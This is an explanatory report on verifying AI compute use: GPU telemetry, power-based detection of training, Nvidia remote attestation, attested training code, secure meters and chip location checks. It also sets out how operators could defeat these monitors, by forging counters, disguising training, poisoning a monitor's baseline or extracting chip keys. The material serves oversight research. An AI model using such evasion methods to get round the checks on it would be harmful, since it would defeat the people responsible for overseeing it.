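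A vendor normally can't see what its chips do after it sells them. In December 2025, Nvidia announced a monitoring service that changes this for customers who choose to use it. The service, Fleet Intelligence, is now generally available and free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin data-centre GPUs. Early users included the cloud company Lambda and the data-centre operator IREN.

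A customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent reads the following data and sends them to a portal that Nvidia hosts:

- power draw, temperature, and any slowing of the chip to stay within limits
- how busy the chip and its memory are
- the state of the links between chips and of the network
- memory errors and other faults
- the versions and settings of drivers and firmware, with an attestation check on the newer chips that the firmware is genuine

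A dashboard shows the customer its whole fleet, grouped by the site or cloud region under which it enrolled the servers. The customer can set alerts, for example for idle chips, and download reports on power use, errors and downtime.

The terms favour the customer. Nvidia describes the data as customer-managed and has published the agent's source code so that customers can see what it sends. The agent is read-only, so it cannot change a chip's settings. Nvidia also said in its first announcement that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. For its own use, Nvidia collects anonymous data about faults across all the enrolled chips to predict failures.

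An overseer with access to a customer's dashboard could count the enrolled chips, see where the customer says they are and track how heavily they are used, which is much more than a sales record shows. But Nvidia built the service to reduce downtime and wasted energy, and does not advertise it as a way to identify training runs. A company that didn't want Nvidia to see its chips could choose not to run the agent.

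A lab could also interfere with the readings. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, point out that whoever controls the server can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters. They explore a method that doesn't rely on trusted counters, in which an outside party sends the GPU a calculation of known difficulty and times the answer, which comes back late if the chip is busy with something else. The chip's designer would know best how fast a genuine chip should answer. But the method can only indicate how busy a chip is, not whether it is training a model or serving one.

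### Telling training from other work

Utilisation figures alone can also fail to distinguish training from inference. The Kempner Institute's *Workload Classification & Health States*, a guide to a GPU monitoring tool, sorts jobs by thresholds drawn from Nvidia's documentation. The tool labels a job "tensor-heavy compute" if the chip's matrix units are active at least 50 per cent of the time and its processor blocks at least 60 per cent. That label covers both training and large-scale inference.

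Patterns over time are more informative. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine built-in counters once a second during 1,404 jobs on nine types of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. The counters measure power, temperature, utilisation, memory use, clock speeds and traffic to the rest of the computer, so they overlap heavily with what Fleet Intelligence collects. Rahman and Tajdari then built a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees, to distinguish training from all other jobs.

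The classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time on 30-second stretches of data. When Rahman and Tajdari withheld all the data from one type of GPU and tested the classifier on that type, accuracy stayed above 99 per cent. The counters record no code, data or model parameters, so a lab could share the readings without revealing its trade secrets. Taking the readings doesn't slow the chip down, whereas a more detailed profiling tool added 1,200 to 5,300 per cent to running times in a study Rahman and Tajdari cite. Engineers can tolerate that delay during a short tuning session, but it would make continuous monitoring by an overseer impractical.

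The classifier wrongly flagged about 3.06 per cent of the 30-second stretches in which no training took place. A chip that serves users all day produces 2,880 such stretches, so at that rate it would trigger about 88 false alarms a day. An overseer would have to wait for a sustained pattern before acting. The approach also depends on readings that no one has falsified, and Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the counters, the channel that carries their data and the monitoring software would all need protection in hardware.

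A measuring device outside the chip avoids much of that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a coil around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 to measure changes in the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open-weight language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, including on models it had not been trained on.

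Training stood out mainly because of the optimiser update, when the chip writes new values for the model's parameters at the end of each training step. This work is limited by memory, so the arithmetic units do little and the current dips. The very high sampling rate mattered little, since the results barely changed when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256. But an inspector would need physical access to the hardware and probably a continuing presence at the site.

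Both of these classifiers learn what training looks like, whereas the monitor in Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) learns what declared work looks like. An operator declares what a chip will be doing, an inspector records the chip's current during that work, and the monitor then flags anything that looks different. On one H200, using a small model of 168 million parameters, the monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training. It caught all 188 bursts of training that Kimpson had placed among declared inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, partly because an alarm starts only when three of five successive windows look wrong.

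The monitor depends on good recordings of permitted work, and Kimpson shows how an honest mistake can ruin it. When he used recordings of only one declared job and left out idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time that the chip was idle, which an inspector would notice at once. When he then used idle time to set the alarm threshold but still left it out of the model of normal work, the threshold rose so high that the monitor missed all 188 bursts. It also raised no false alarms, so it appeared to work properly. An inspector can expose this fault by running known training as a test. The faulty monitor flagged 0.17 per cent of it, while the sound one flagged all of it.

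*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) asks whether a single meter for a large data centre could detect training, which would avoid the work of clamping a coil to every chip. When thousands of chips train one model together, they alternate between calculating, which draws a lot of power, and exchanging results, which draws less, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. The paper's method follows that rhythm even as it speeds up and slows down. It detected at least 96 per cent of training runs in five-minute windows, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, with a meter that took only two readings a second.

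Those results come from simulated power data. Kimpson and colleagues based the training part on published measurements, but constructed the inference part themselves and have not checked it against real traces. They also warn that other work may produce the rhythm the meter detects, including servers that only read users' prompts and large batches of model evaluations. Batteries that a data centre installs to protect the electricity grid could smooth the rhythm away, in which case the meter would have to sit between the batteries and the chips.

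O'Gara and colleagues suggest that an overseer could also recognise frontier training by the number of chips involved, their steady high throughput and the pattern of network traffic between them, measured at the chips or at the network switches. Rahman and Tajdari found that training spread over several GPUs was easier to detect than training on one, which fits this suggestion, but their largest machines had only eight GPUs and a frontier run uses tens of thousands. Disguising the training can lower detection rates, to below half in the hardest tests, though it usually makes training slower or less efficient.

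### Whether knowing the design helps

These classifiers did well without inside knowledge from a lab or a chip designer, so such knowledge could improve them only a little on ordinary, small-scale work. But none of the studies used a frontier training run. The models in Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings had at most 21 billion parameters, and the largest that Rahman and Tajdari trained had about 70 billion.

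Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that each of their five-second training recordings contained at least one complete optimiser update. In a large run, a recording that short can miss the update. Zhao and colleagues measured one of DeepSeek-V3's training steps at about 19.9 seconds, of which the optimiser update took 0.29. A five-second recording started at random would therefore contain a complete update only about a quarter of the time.

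The data-centre method would have a similar problem. Kimpson and colleagues searched for rhythms of between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, while DeepSeek-V3's training steps repeated about 0.05 times per second. Shorter cycles within each step might still reveal the training, but nobody has tested this. A designer whose engineers had profiled the run could tell an inspector which rhythm to look for and how long to record. Someone without that knowledge could widen the search, but might pick up more rhythms unrelated to training.

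The designer's knowledge could also matter in reinforcement learning. Producing the model's attempts is the same work for a chip as answering users, and the parameters change only between batches of attempts. If a lab runs the attempts and the updates on different chips, most of the chips used in the training will look as if they are serving customers. A designer that knew how the lab divided the work would know which chips to compare. None of the studies reports testing this at large scale.

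A chip designer's inside knowledge may be most valuable for measuring how much computing a lab has done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy that an Nvidia A100 needs for each operation. It ranged from 0.786 picojoules, for 8-bit numbers that were all zero, to 19.5 picojoules, for 32-bit numbers chosen to make the circuits use more energy. The same electricity reading could therefore correspond to amounts of computing that differ by a factor of 25. For 16-bit arithmetic alone, the range narrowed to a factor of two. A designer would probably know which number formats a lab uses, because labs discuss them with designers when planning a chip.

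Knowing the declared number format is still far from enough to rule out undeclared work. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much undeclared work an inspector could not rule out from a power record if the declared work used 16-bit numbers. In the worst case, it was 116 per cent of what the chip could do in the whole period. The figure can exceed 100 because the undeclared work might use 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast. When they assumed the inspector had much more information, including the ability to rerun the declared work at an observed clock speed and voltage, the figure fell to 5.9 per cent. So a designer's general knowledge of a lab's plans would help an inspector less than access to the actual job.

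*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that most inference will involve a small number of popular models, and that inspectors could match each one to a recorded signature. Whenever a new type of workload appears, someone with access to its code has to update the classifier. Early copies of models could give chip designers some of that access. A designer that receives a model weeks before release could run it on its own chips and record its signature by launch day.

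Whether that would work depends on how similar two chips of the same type are. Kimpson made his recordings on the same GPU he later monitored, so his results don't show whether a signature from the designer's laboratory would fit a chip in a customer's data centre. Labs also often rewrite their low-level code, as Anthropic did with its attention kernel on Trainium, and a rewrite could change the signature. The designer would need a new copy of the code after each rewrite, and a lab that treated the designer as DeepSeek treated Nvidia over V4 would not provide one.

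## How remote attestation works and what shared design work could add

An overseer needs a reason to trust what a chip or its operator reports. Whoever controls a server can forge its GPU's counters, and power monitoring can fail too. Kimpson found that if an operator secretly trains a model while an inspector is recording permitted work, the power monitor can later miss hidden training. Remote attestation addresses this problem by having the chip sign a statement with a key that its operator doesn't have. If the statement covered the job's software, the inspector could check that the recording showed the permitted job, but today's GPUs sign a much narrower statement.

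### Attestation on an Nvidia GPU

Nvidia publishes only an outline of how its GPUs perform remote attestation. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), Gu, Valdez and colleagues pieced together the details for the H100 from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted messages.

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a secret key into fuses on the chip. Every chip has a different key, nobody can change it, and only a security processor on the chip can read it. This is the chip's root of trust. Nvidia also signs a certificate that identifies the chip as genuine.
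2. When the chip starts, a small program built permanently into it checks and loads the firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip. The chip measures each component by taking a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the component changes. It then mixes its secret key with some of these measurements to make a second key, the attestation key, so different firmware leads to a different key.
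3. The verifier sends the chip a random number. The chip has to include this number in its report, which stops an operator from reusing an old one.
4. The chip signs a report with its attestation key. The report holds 64 records of firmware and settings, and identifies the versions of the firmware and the driver (the software through which the host computer controls the GPU).
5. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates that connects the attestation key to the chip's built-in key, and the built-in key to Nvidia. It uses its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate, in case someone has tampered with the one on the server, and asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of the others.
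6. The verifier downloads Nvidia's signed reference values for those versions and compares them with the chip's measurements. A single mismatch means the chip fails.

The attestation exchange is quick. *EnclaveX* (2026) timed it at about 1.2 seconds for an H200 and the processor that controls it, with the verifier on the same machine.

Nvidia runs a cloud verifier, the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service, which returns a signed result that other software can check. According to Nvidia's *Advanced Documentation*, customers can also run a verifier on their own machines or manage the whole process themselves. *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API*, from the internet standards body IETF, shows how anyone can download the reference values.

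A regulator could therefore run its own verifier, but it would still depend on Nvidia for the root certificate, the list of revoked keys and the reference values. It would also have no easy way to check that the firmware does only what Nvidia says it does. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest obstacle to using attestation for governance.

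Nvidia introduced GPU attestation with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, as part of its confidential computing mode. This mode encrypts data entering and leaving the GPU so that the server's owner can't read it. Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips also support attestation, and customers of Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence monitoring service can check every enrolled GPU from those two generations daily or on demand.

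Attestation also gives Nvidia some information about where its chips are. According to the privacy notices for the cloud verifier and the service that supplies the reference values, Nvidia collects IP addresses and each GPU's unique identity. It promises to delete them when it no longer needs them for purposes such as security and troubleshooting. A local verifier normally still contacts Nvidia to download the reference values and check whether the chip's certificates are valid.

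### What a pass proves

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists 31 items that the latest version of an attestation result can contain for each GPU. Most record whether the certificates, signatures and measurements passed. The others include the chip's model and unique identifier, its firmware and driver versions, and whether its debugging functions are enabled. A pass therefore proves that the chip is a genuine Nvidia GPU with known firmware and settings.

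Nvidia's remote attestation can't prove anything about the customer's job, because Nvidia produces the reference values when it builds the driver and firmware, before the customer has written the program that will run on the chip.

Suppose two data centres each have 20,000 H100s with the same firmware, drivers and settings. One is training a frontier model and the other is forecasting the weather with a conventional simulation. Every chip in both buildings passes attestation, and the results differ only in details such as the chips' identifiers and the verifier's random numbers. An overseer with all 40,000 results couldn't tell which building was training a model, what data it was using or who the customer was. The overseer also wouldn't know whether either operator had more chips elsewhere, because attestation covers only the chips that someone presents for checking.

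Power readings might well distinguish the two buildings, but the AI lab may be trying to disguise its work, and the weather forecaster may want to prove that it isn't doing AI work. To tell them apart reliably, an overseer would need a trustworthy record of each job, including how much computing it used and which chips ran it.

### Attesting the job

A GPU takes its instructions from a host processor, so the host's software must be attested too. Recent Intel and AMD processors can create a confidential virtual machine, an isolated environment whose memory the rest of the server can't read. The processor computes a hash of the software loaded into the virtual machine at launch and signs it. From the signed hash and the GPU's report, a verifier can determine which software started and which GPU it controls. The weather forecaster could then show that its chips had started a program with a particular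 hash.

That hash is of little use until someone has examined the program it identifies, as the Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) points out. The group, which writes industry standards for attestation, suggests that one trusted audit could serve all of a cloud company's customers. A launch measurement also covers only the software present when the job starts. If that software accepts new code, the operator can start it as a weather program and load a training script an hour later. The software would have to refuse unapproved code or add a signed record of everything it loads.

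Companies already do this for inference. Apple, Google and Meta run services in which even the company hosting the model can't read users' requests, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. In the usual design, as Gloria Z describes it, the user's app acts as the verifier and sends nothing until the server has passed the check, while the company publishes records of its software for outsiders to inspect. Training is harder because labs change their training code often and treat it as a trade secret, which gives them good reason not to publish it.

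*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes a way to check a job without showing the overseer the code. The operator declares whether the job is training or inference, and where in memory the model's parameters and data will be. Attested system software then checks the job and issues a certificate that the overseer can see.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this kind of attestation as still in need of research. The main limitation it gives is that confidential computing didn't yet work across several GPUs. That is now out of date, at least for GPUs within a single server. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) trained and served models on eight B200s in confidential mode. A frontier training run would need the same protection across thousands of servers.

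Several prototypes attest to specific AI tasks. *Attestable Audits* (2025) runs safety tests on a model inside trusted hardware, so a developer can prove the results without handing over the model. The prototype was very slow because it had to run a compressed model on an ordinary processor. Suitable GPUs might cut the overhead to about a factor of five. AICert is meant to certify how a developer trained a model, but RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* advised against using it in production as of August 2025.

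*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that certifies the training itself. At each step, the software takes fingerprints of the model's parameters, the training algorithm's internal state and the batch of data, and adds them to a signed chain that breaks if any entry is later changed. It also repeats a random sample of steps to check that the recorded data produce the recorded change in the model. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the software increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

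Random checks are good at catching persistent cheating. If the software repeats 1 per cent of the steps at random, a lab that falsifies 300 steps has about a 5 per cent chance of escaping detection (0.99<sup>300</sup>). But a lab that falsifies a single step, perhaps to swap in a model it trained elsewhere, would escape 99 per cent of the time if random repetition were the only safeguard.

Liu and Sharma's prototype also protects its signing program by scrambling the code, and they assume that the lab can't forge its signatures. A key built into the chip could provide a firmer basis for that assumption. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) takes a step in this direction by keeping the model and the checking program inside a trusted processor while an ordinary GPU does the heavy arithmetic. The processor checks the GPU by repeating random parts of its work, so the method could cover older GPUs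 that have no attestation of their own.

All these prototypes certify only work that someone chooses to declare. If the weather forecaster were secretly training a model at night, it would not request a certificate for that job.

### Accounting for all the computing

An overseer can look for undeclared work by comparing the work a cluster declared with the work it could have done. O'Gara and colleagues describe a meter for this purpose. The chip counts clock cycles, or another measure of activity, inside a protected area and signs the total with its own key. The verifier then checks the signature with a public key it received beforehand.

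The H100's existing counters are meant for debugging and don't resist tampering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares three ways to build something better:

| Design | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt the existing counters | Cheapest, because the circuits exist | Easiest to tamper with |
| Add a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure | One boundary to defend, and outsiders could inspect an open design | A single point of failure, with an unknown effect on speed |
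| Spread thousands of small security blocks over the chip | An attacker has to defeat many blocks | The blocks are physically exposed |

The third design would need little space on the chip. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each come to 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. Time is the greater obstacle. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop a full system, and another four years to get it into enough data centres. A designer that started now would complete both steps between about 2032 and 2034.

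A signed count alone wouldn't distinguish the two data centres, because both do an enormous number of operations. A separate count for each number format would help a little, because conventional weather simulations mostly use 32-bit and 64-bit numbers, while AI training mostly uses 16-bit and 8-bit ones.

The weather forecaster could do better by collecting a signed receipt for every job. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) considers almost exactly this case: an operator of scientific simulations combines a month's receipts into proof that its chips did no AI work. The receipts have to cover nearly all of the chips' time. At the H100's peak speed for 16-bit numbers, 20,000 chips could do this much in 30 days:

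20,000 × 989 trillion per second × 2.59 million seconds ≈ 5.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

The receipts would have to account for more than 80 per cent of the month to rule out a hidden training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the European Union's threshold. Over three months, they would have to account for about 94 per cent. If the hidden run used the faster 8-bit numbers, the unaccounted share would have to be half as large.

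Chip-hours are a sensible measure of that coverage, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses them. Few jobs run near a chip's peak speed. DeepSeek-V3's training reached about 40 per cent of the peak for 16-bit numbers, so if coverage were measured only by counting operations, more than half of a cluster's capacity would seem unaccounted for even if its operator had declared every job. With chip-hours, if attested software reserves a chip for one approved job, the whole hour counts as covered, however busy the chip was.

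### Linking the chips

Twenty thousand valid reports don't show that 20,000 chips worked together. O'Gara and colleagues explain that this is hard to establish from inside the cluster because a host processor can detect only its own server's connections, and a network switch can detect only the devices plugged into it.

They suggest giving the chips keys to encrypt their traffic. Two chips could exchange data only if they had the right keys, so whoever issued the keys would know which chips could work together. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a similar scheme in which each chip checks that its neighbours hold a certificate from the verifier. The AI lab in the example then couldn't secretly add unregistered chips to its cluster.

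Parts of such a system are already on sale. The H100 didn't encrypt the fast links between GPUs, but *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the Blackwell generation does. Nvidia's attestation results can include identifiers for the connections between a GPU and its switches. Nvidia's latest link switch and several of its network cards also support attestation, according to the company's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*.

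Nobody has yet combined these parts into a record of a whole training cluster. Operators regularly replace broken chips, so the record would have to allow for replacements without letting operators secretly add other chips. Many clusters also mix equipment from different companies. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an attacker might need to compromise only a few devices, which could carry averaged updates to a model's parameters between clusters that look separate. This gets easier as methods for training over slow connections improve.

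False alarms could also be expensive. If one healthy chip in a thousand failed its daily check, a 20,000-chip cluster would have 20 false alarms a day. The Trusted Computing Group notes that a bad attestation result can lead to hardware worth millions being rejected, and that a large AI computer has almost no spare parts.

A government could limit how fast small groups of chips exchange data with anything outside the group, instead of recording which chips work together. This would slow a large training run, but it would also slow weather simulations, in which each chip handles one region and has to swap results with its neighbours at every step. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds no published analysis of a speed limit that would block frontier training while allowing other scientific computing.

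### Known weaknesses

Attestation is only as reliable as the hardware that protects the key and the measurements. Gu and colleagues found that the H100 encrypted the contents of commands sent between the processor and GPU but left much of the surrounding information readable. Anyone controlling the server could see what kinds of command the GPU received, and might be able to repeat, drop or reorder them. The duration of some transfers could also reveal their size. The researchers reported all their findings to Nvidia's security team. They couldn't assess some of Nvidia's software because its code is closed.

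Attackers can also target the host processor, because breaking into its confidential virtual machine undermines the GPU's protection too. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in Intel's and AMD's confidential virtual machine technology, and the companies have to fix them with firmware updates. An overseer would therefore have to require recent firmware, which attestation can check.

Physical attacks are harder to deal with. Nvidia's security model covers an attacker who controls the server's software and intercepts traffic to the GPU, but not one who opens the chip's packaging to probe the circuits inside, which is difficult and likely to ruin the chip. That limit is reasonable for a cloud customer worried about a curious host, but a government overseer may face an owner who has thousands of chips, keeps them for years and can accept ruining some. If the owner extracted one chip's built-in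 key, it could sign false reports in that chip's name until Nvidia found out and revoked the certificate.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that a treaty should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, because perfect protection against a determined state is unrealistic. Nuclear inspectors use seals in much the same way. Someone would then have to inspect the chips in person.

### What a lab's help would add

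Chip designers can build much of this without learning anything new about AI models. The table shows where an AI company's input would be useful.

| Part of the system | State of development | Useful input from an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in keys, secure start-up and certificates | On sale since Hopper | None |
| Resistance to physical tampering | Limited | None |
| Encrypted links between GPUs | On sale since Blackwell | How its models spread work over chips |
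| Signed operation counts | Counters exist, but no secure meter | Number formats, and how counts relate to training |
| Attested training code | Small prototypes | The code, or a realistic substitute |
| Records of whole clusters | Separate parts only | Cluster layouts, failure rates and repair routines |

Performance is the strongest argument for involving a lab. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, compared the same B200s with confidential mode on and off. With it on, arithmetic ran at almost full speed. Most of the slowdown came from communication, and the size of the slowdown varied enormously with the software.

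One source of delay is the encrypted channel through which the host sends commands to the GPU. Each command takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. When Asad and Grunseid ran a model with 9 billion parameters on widely used software, each step of writing a reply needed about 185 commands:

185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

Without encryption, the step took 4.5 milliseconds, so confidential mode made it about 50 per cent longer. In a synthetic test, bundling all of a step's commands into one cut the slowdown from 141 per cent to 4 per cent. An engineer who knows how a lab's software issues commands can find speedups like this quickly.

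The other source is encrypted traffic between GPUs, and the performance penalty depends on how a model's work is divided among them. Asad and Grunseid tested one model that used tensor parallelism, a traffic-heavy method that DeepSeek did without on its H800s. As prompts grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, the penalty rose from 9 to 14.5 per cent. For a different model without tensor parallelism in its attention layers, the penalty fell from 11 to 2 per cent. A chip designer that knew which method a lab's next model would use could decide how much encryption hardware to put on the links. The lab could also change its methods to suit the chip, as DeepSeek did.

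With well-configured software, Asad and Grunseid measured a performance loss of about 1 to 3 per cent for inference and 10 to 13 per cent for training on eight GPUs. At that rate, a 57-day training run, like DeepSeek-V3's, would take about a week longer. A lab would notice that delay, and nobody has published the figure for a frontier-sized cluster. Still, outsiders got these results with mostly public models and software and some fixes from Nvidia. Such work can therefore start without inside knowledge from a lab, although that knowledge would speed it up and make it more realistic.

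A lab's input would also help a designer decide what a meter should count. A counter on the matrix units would catch most of the arithmetic in training, but the designer would have to decide whether to count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, and whether to count operations on zeros that only pad a batch. A lab's measurements would show how much these choices matter. They would also help an overseer interpret the total. DeepSeek-V3 needed about 250 billion operations per token, so a signed count of 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> would imply 14.8 trillion training tokens, which the overseer could compare with the lab's declaration.

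These measurements are harder to get in confidential mode, where Nvidia turns off detailed profiling because a profiler could leak protected data. Engineers from the lab and the designer would have to tune a job in ordinary mode and then run it in confidential mode. A meter for oversight would have to release its totals without revealing the finer details that Nvidia hides.

Two obstacles remain that a lab can't remove by advising a chip designer. First, the chip accepts only firmware that its designer has signed, so nobody can add a meter to the firmware without the designer's consent. Second, the verifier of attested training needs to know what the approved code does, and a lab doesn't show this by telling Nvidia or Amazon about batch sizes and number formats. The lab would have to show its code to an auditor or accept automatic checks on it.

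### What AI companies have asked for

AI companies have asked for some of this technology themselves, mainly to protect their models from theft. In May 2024, OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* called for six security measures, including trusted computing for AI accelerators. As The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI* explains, this means GPUs should be able to prove their identity cryptographically, and a model's parameters should stay encrypted until they are loaded onto the GPUs.

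Nvidia has since begun selling much of this. Blackwell added encryption for the GPU's memory and for the links between GPUs, and confidential mode now works across the eight GPUs of a server. OpenAI's public call in May 2024 can't have led to Blackwell's new circuits, because Nvidia had announced the chips two months earlier. If Nvidia's lead times resemble Amazon's, a request made that May would have reached finished chips in late 2025 at the earliest, so Vera Rubin is the first generation it could have shaped. OpenAI may have made the same request privately before then, but cloud customers with sensitive data also wanted these features.

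Anthropic has a similar interest. Its *Confidential Inference Paper*, written with the security company Pattern Labs, describes how to keep both users' data and the model secret from whoever runs the servers. It covers accelerators that support confidential computing themselves and systems that connect an accelerator to a protected environment on the host processor. The second approach matters to a company that uses several kinds of chip, because the chips may not all offer the same protection.

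OpenAI has also asked for features that could help it control its models. In a keynote at the AI Infra Summit in September 2025, its head of hardware, Richard Ho, called for kill switches built into AI clusters, telemetry to detect abnormal behaviour, and secure execution paths in processors and accelerators, according to TechRadar's *The models are really devious*. An OpenAI job notice for a hardware security architect includes making outside partners' hardware meet the company's "trusted computing and cryptographic requirements". An outside overseer could use much of the same equipment, but OpenAI could install all of it in its own clusters without giving anyone else access to the telemetry or the kill switches.

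## Whether chip designers will use what they know for oversight

A chip designer's knowledge helps an overseer only if the designer shares it or a government can demand it. Designers have strong commercial reasons to keep it private. But in November 2026 Nvidia, under heavy political pressure, began demanding and checking far more information about some of its customers.

### Why a vendor might keep quiet

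Much of what a designer knows about a lab is the lab's secret. Anthropic's Jonathan Gray called the company's model architectures trade secrets, and US law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A lab therefore has good reason to have a designer sign a confidentiality agreement before describing an unreleased model. The lab could then sue the designer for volunteering the description to a regulator. These agreements usually allow disclosures that the law requires, so even a designer that wanted to help might prefer to wait for a formal demand.

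The lab can also switch to another chip vendor. DeepSeek gave its V4 model to Huawei's engineers before Nvidia's, and Anthropic runs Claude on four kinds of chip. A lab with its own chip team has even less need to share confidential information with a vendor.

A vendor may also have invested in the lab. Nvidia, for example, has agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. If Nvidia gave a regulator evidence that delayed one of Anthropic's models, it could lose chip sales and some of the value of its investment.

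Chip designers also have to worry about foreign buyers. In 2025, Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, apparently because of an American bill to track them. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no kill switches or backdoors, and argued that both were bad ideas. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that the tracking under discussion required neither. But talk of tracking does Nvidia the same damage as talk of backdoors, because both make overseas customers trust its chips less. Some might switch to Huawei, although Huawei's chips were well behind Nvidia's in quality and quantity.

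Nvidia now has less to lose in China. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the company has told investors to expect no revenue there and has stopped selling the H200, the most advanced chip it had a licence to sell. Sales of less advanced chips still brought in $2.4 billion last quarter.

### Why it might cooperate

A vendor needs its government's permission to export, and that permission is valuable. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give up 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips in return for licences to sell them to China (Reason, 2025). Handing over information costs less. Resellers make the same calculation. Richard Rudometkin, whose company sells Nvidia servers in Malaysia, said the company would adopt Nvidia's monitoring service if that helped his customers get approval (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence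 Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

Location records for chips would also help a vendor answer claims about smuggling. In 2025, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. On 3 December 2026, Huang acknowledged to senators that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

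Finally, a vendor may cooperate to head off stricter rules. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, plans a bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. For a company that campaigns against kill switches, reporting a chip's location is far less objectionable than this requirement.

Nvidia's recent conduct fits these incentives. In early November 2026, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* that Nvidia had told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, it also made its monitoring programme a condition of official partner status in that region. Later that month, Faisal (2026) reported in *Nvidia Now Demands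 Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* that Nvidia was demanding customer lists from neoclouds, the newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs, before allocating them chips. Nvidia also wanted to know how much capacity each customer needed, according to the same report. This information would help it ration scarce chips as well as comply with export law.

On 30 November, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence, the monitoring service it had introduced as a voluntary tool a year earlier. It also promised to keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery and to set up a team to test the national security risk of its products, services and customers. Huang faced the senators three days later. Martin links the announcement to scrutiny of Nvidia's export compliance. That scrutiny had intensified after news reports of Huang's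 relationship with a technology executive whose former employer is under US investigation for smuggling GPUs to China.

So a vendor can change its position quickly when its export business is at risk. But these demands all apply to overseas cloud companies, most of which depend on Nvidia more than it depends on them. A large American lab has more bargaining power, and Nvidia doesn't need an export licence to sell to it in the United States.

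### Location verification

Location verification is the easiest kind of oversight for chip designers to cooperate with, because it reveals nothing about a customer's models and the parts it needs are already on the chip. The designer does have to sign the new firmware it requires.

The usual proposal relies on the speed of light. As in attestation, a server sends the chip a random number and gets back a signed reply, but this server is at a known place (a landmark) and times the exchange. The signal has to travel both ways, so:

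greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip delay ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum, so a round-trip delay of 1 millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to about 100 kilometres. The 150-kilometre limit is safer to enforce because a radio link is faster than fibre.

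Suppose a chip is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur, but a smuggler has taken it to Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away. A signal from a server in Kuala Lumpur would take at least 17 milliseconds to reach Shenzhen and return in a vacuum, and about 25 in fibre. A chip that answers the server within 10 milliseconds therefore can't be in Shenzhen. The smuggler can add delay but can't remove it, so he can make the chip seem farther from the server than it is, but not nearer.

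Cables don't run straight, and network equipment and signing add delay, so chips that are where their owners say also seem farther away than they are. The full attestation exchange on an H200 takes about 1.2 seconds, which would allow a distance of 180,000 kilometres, more than four times round the Earth. The server therefore has to time a much shorter exchange, or subtract the time a genuine chip needs to sign, which the designer would know best.

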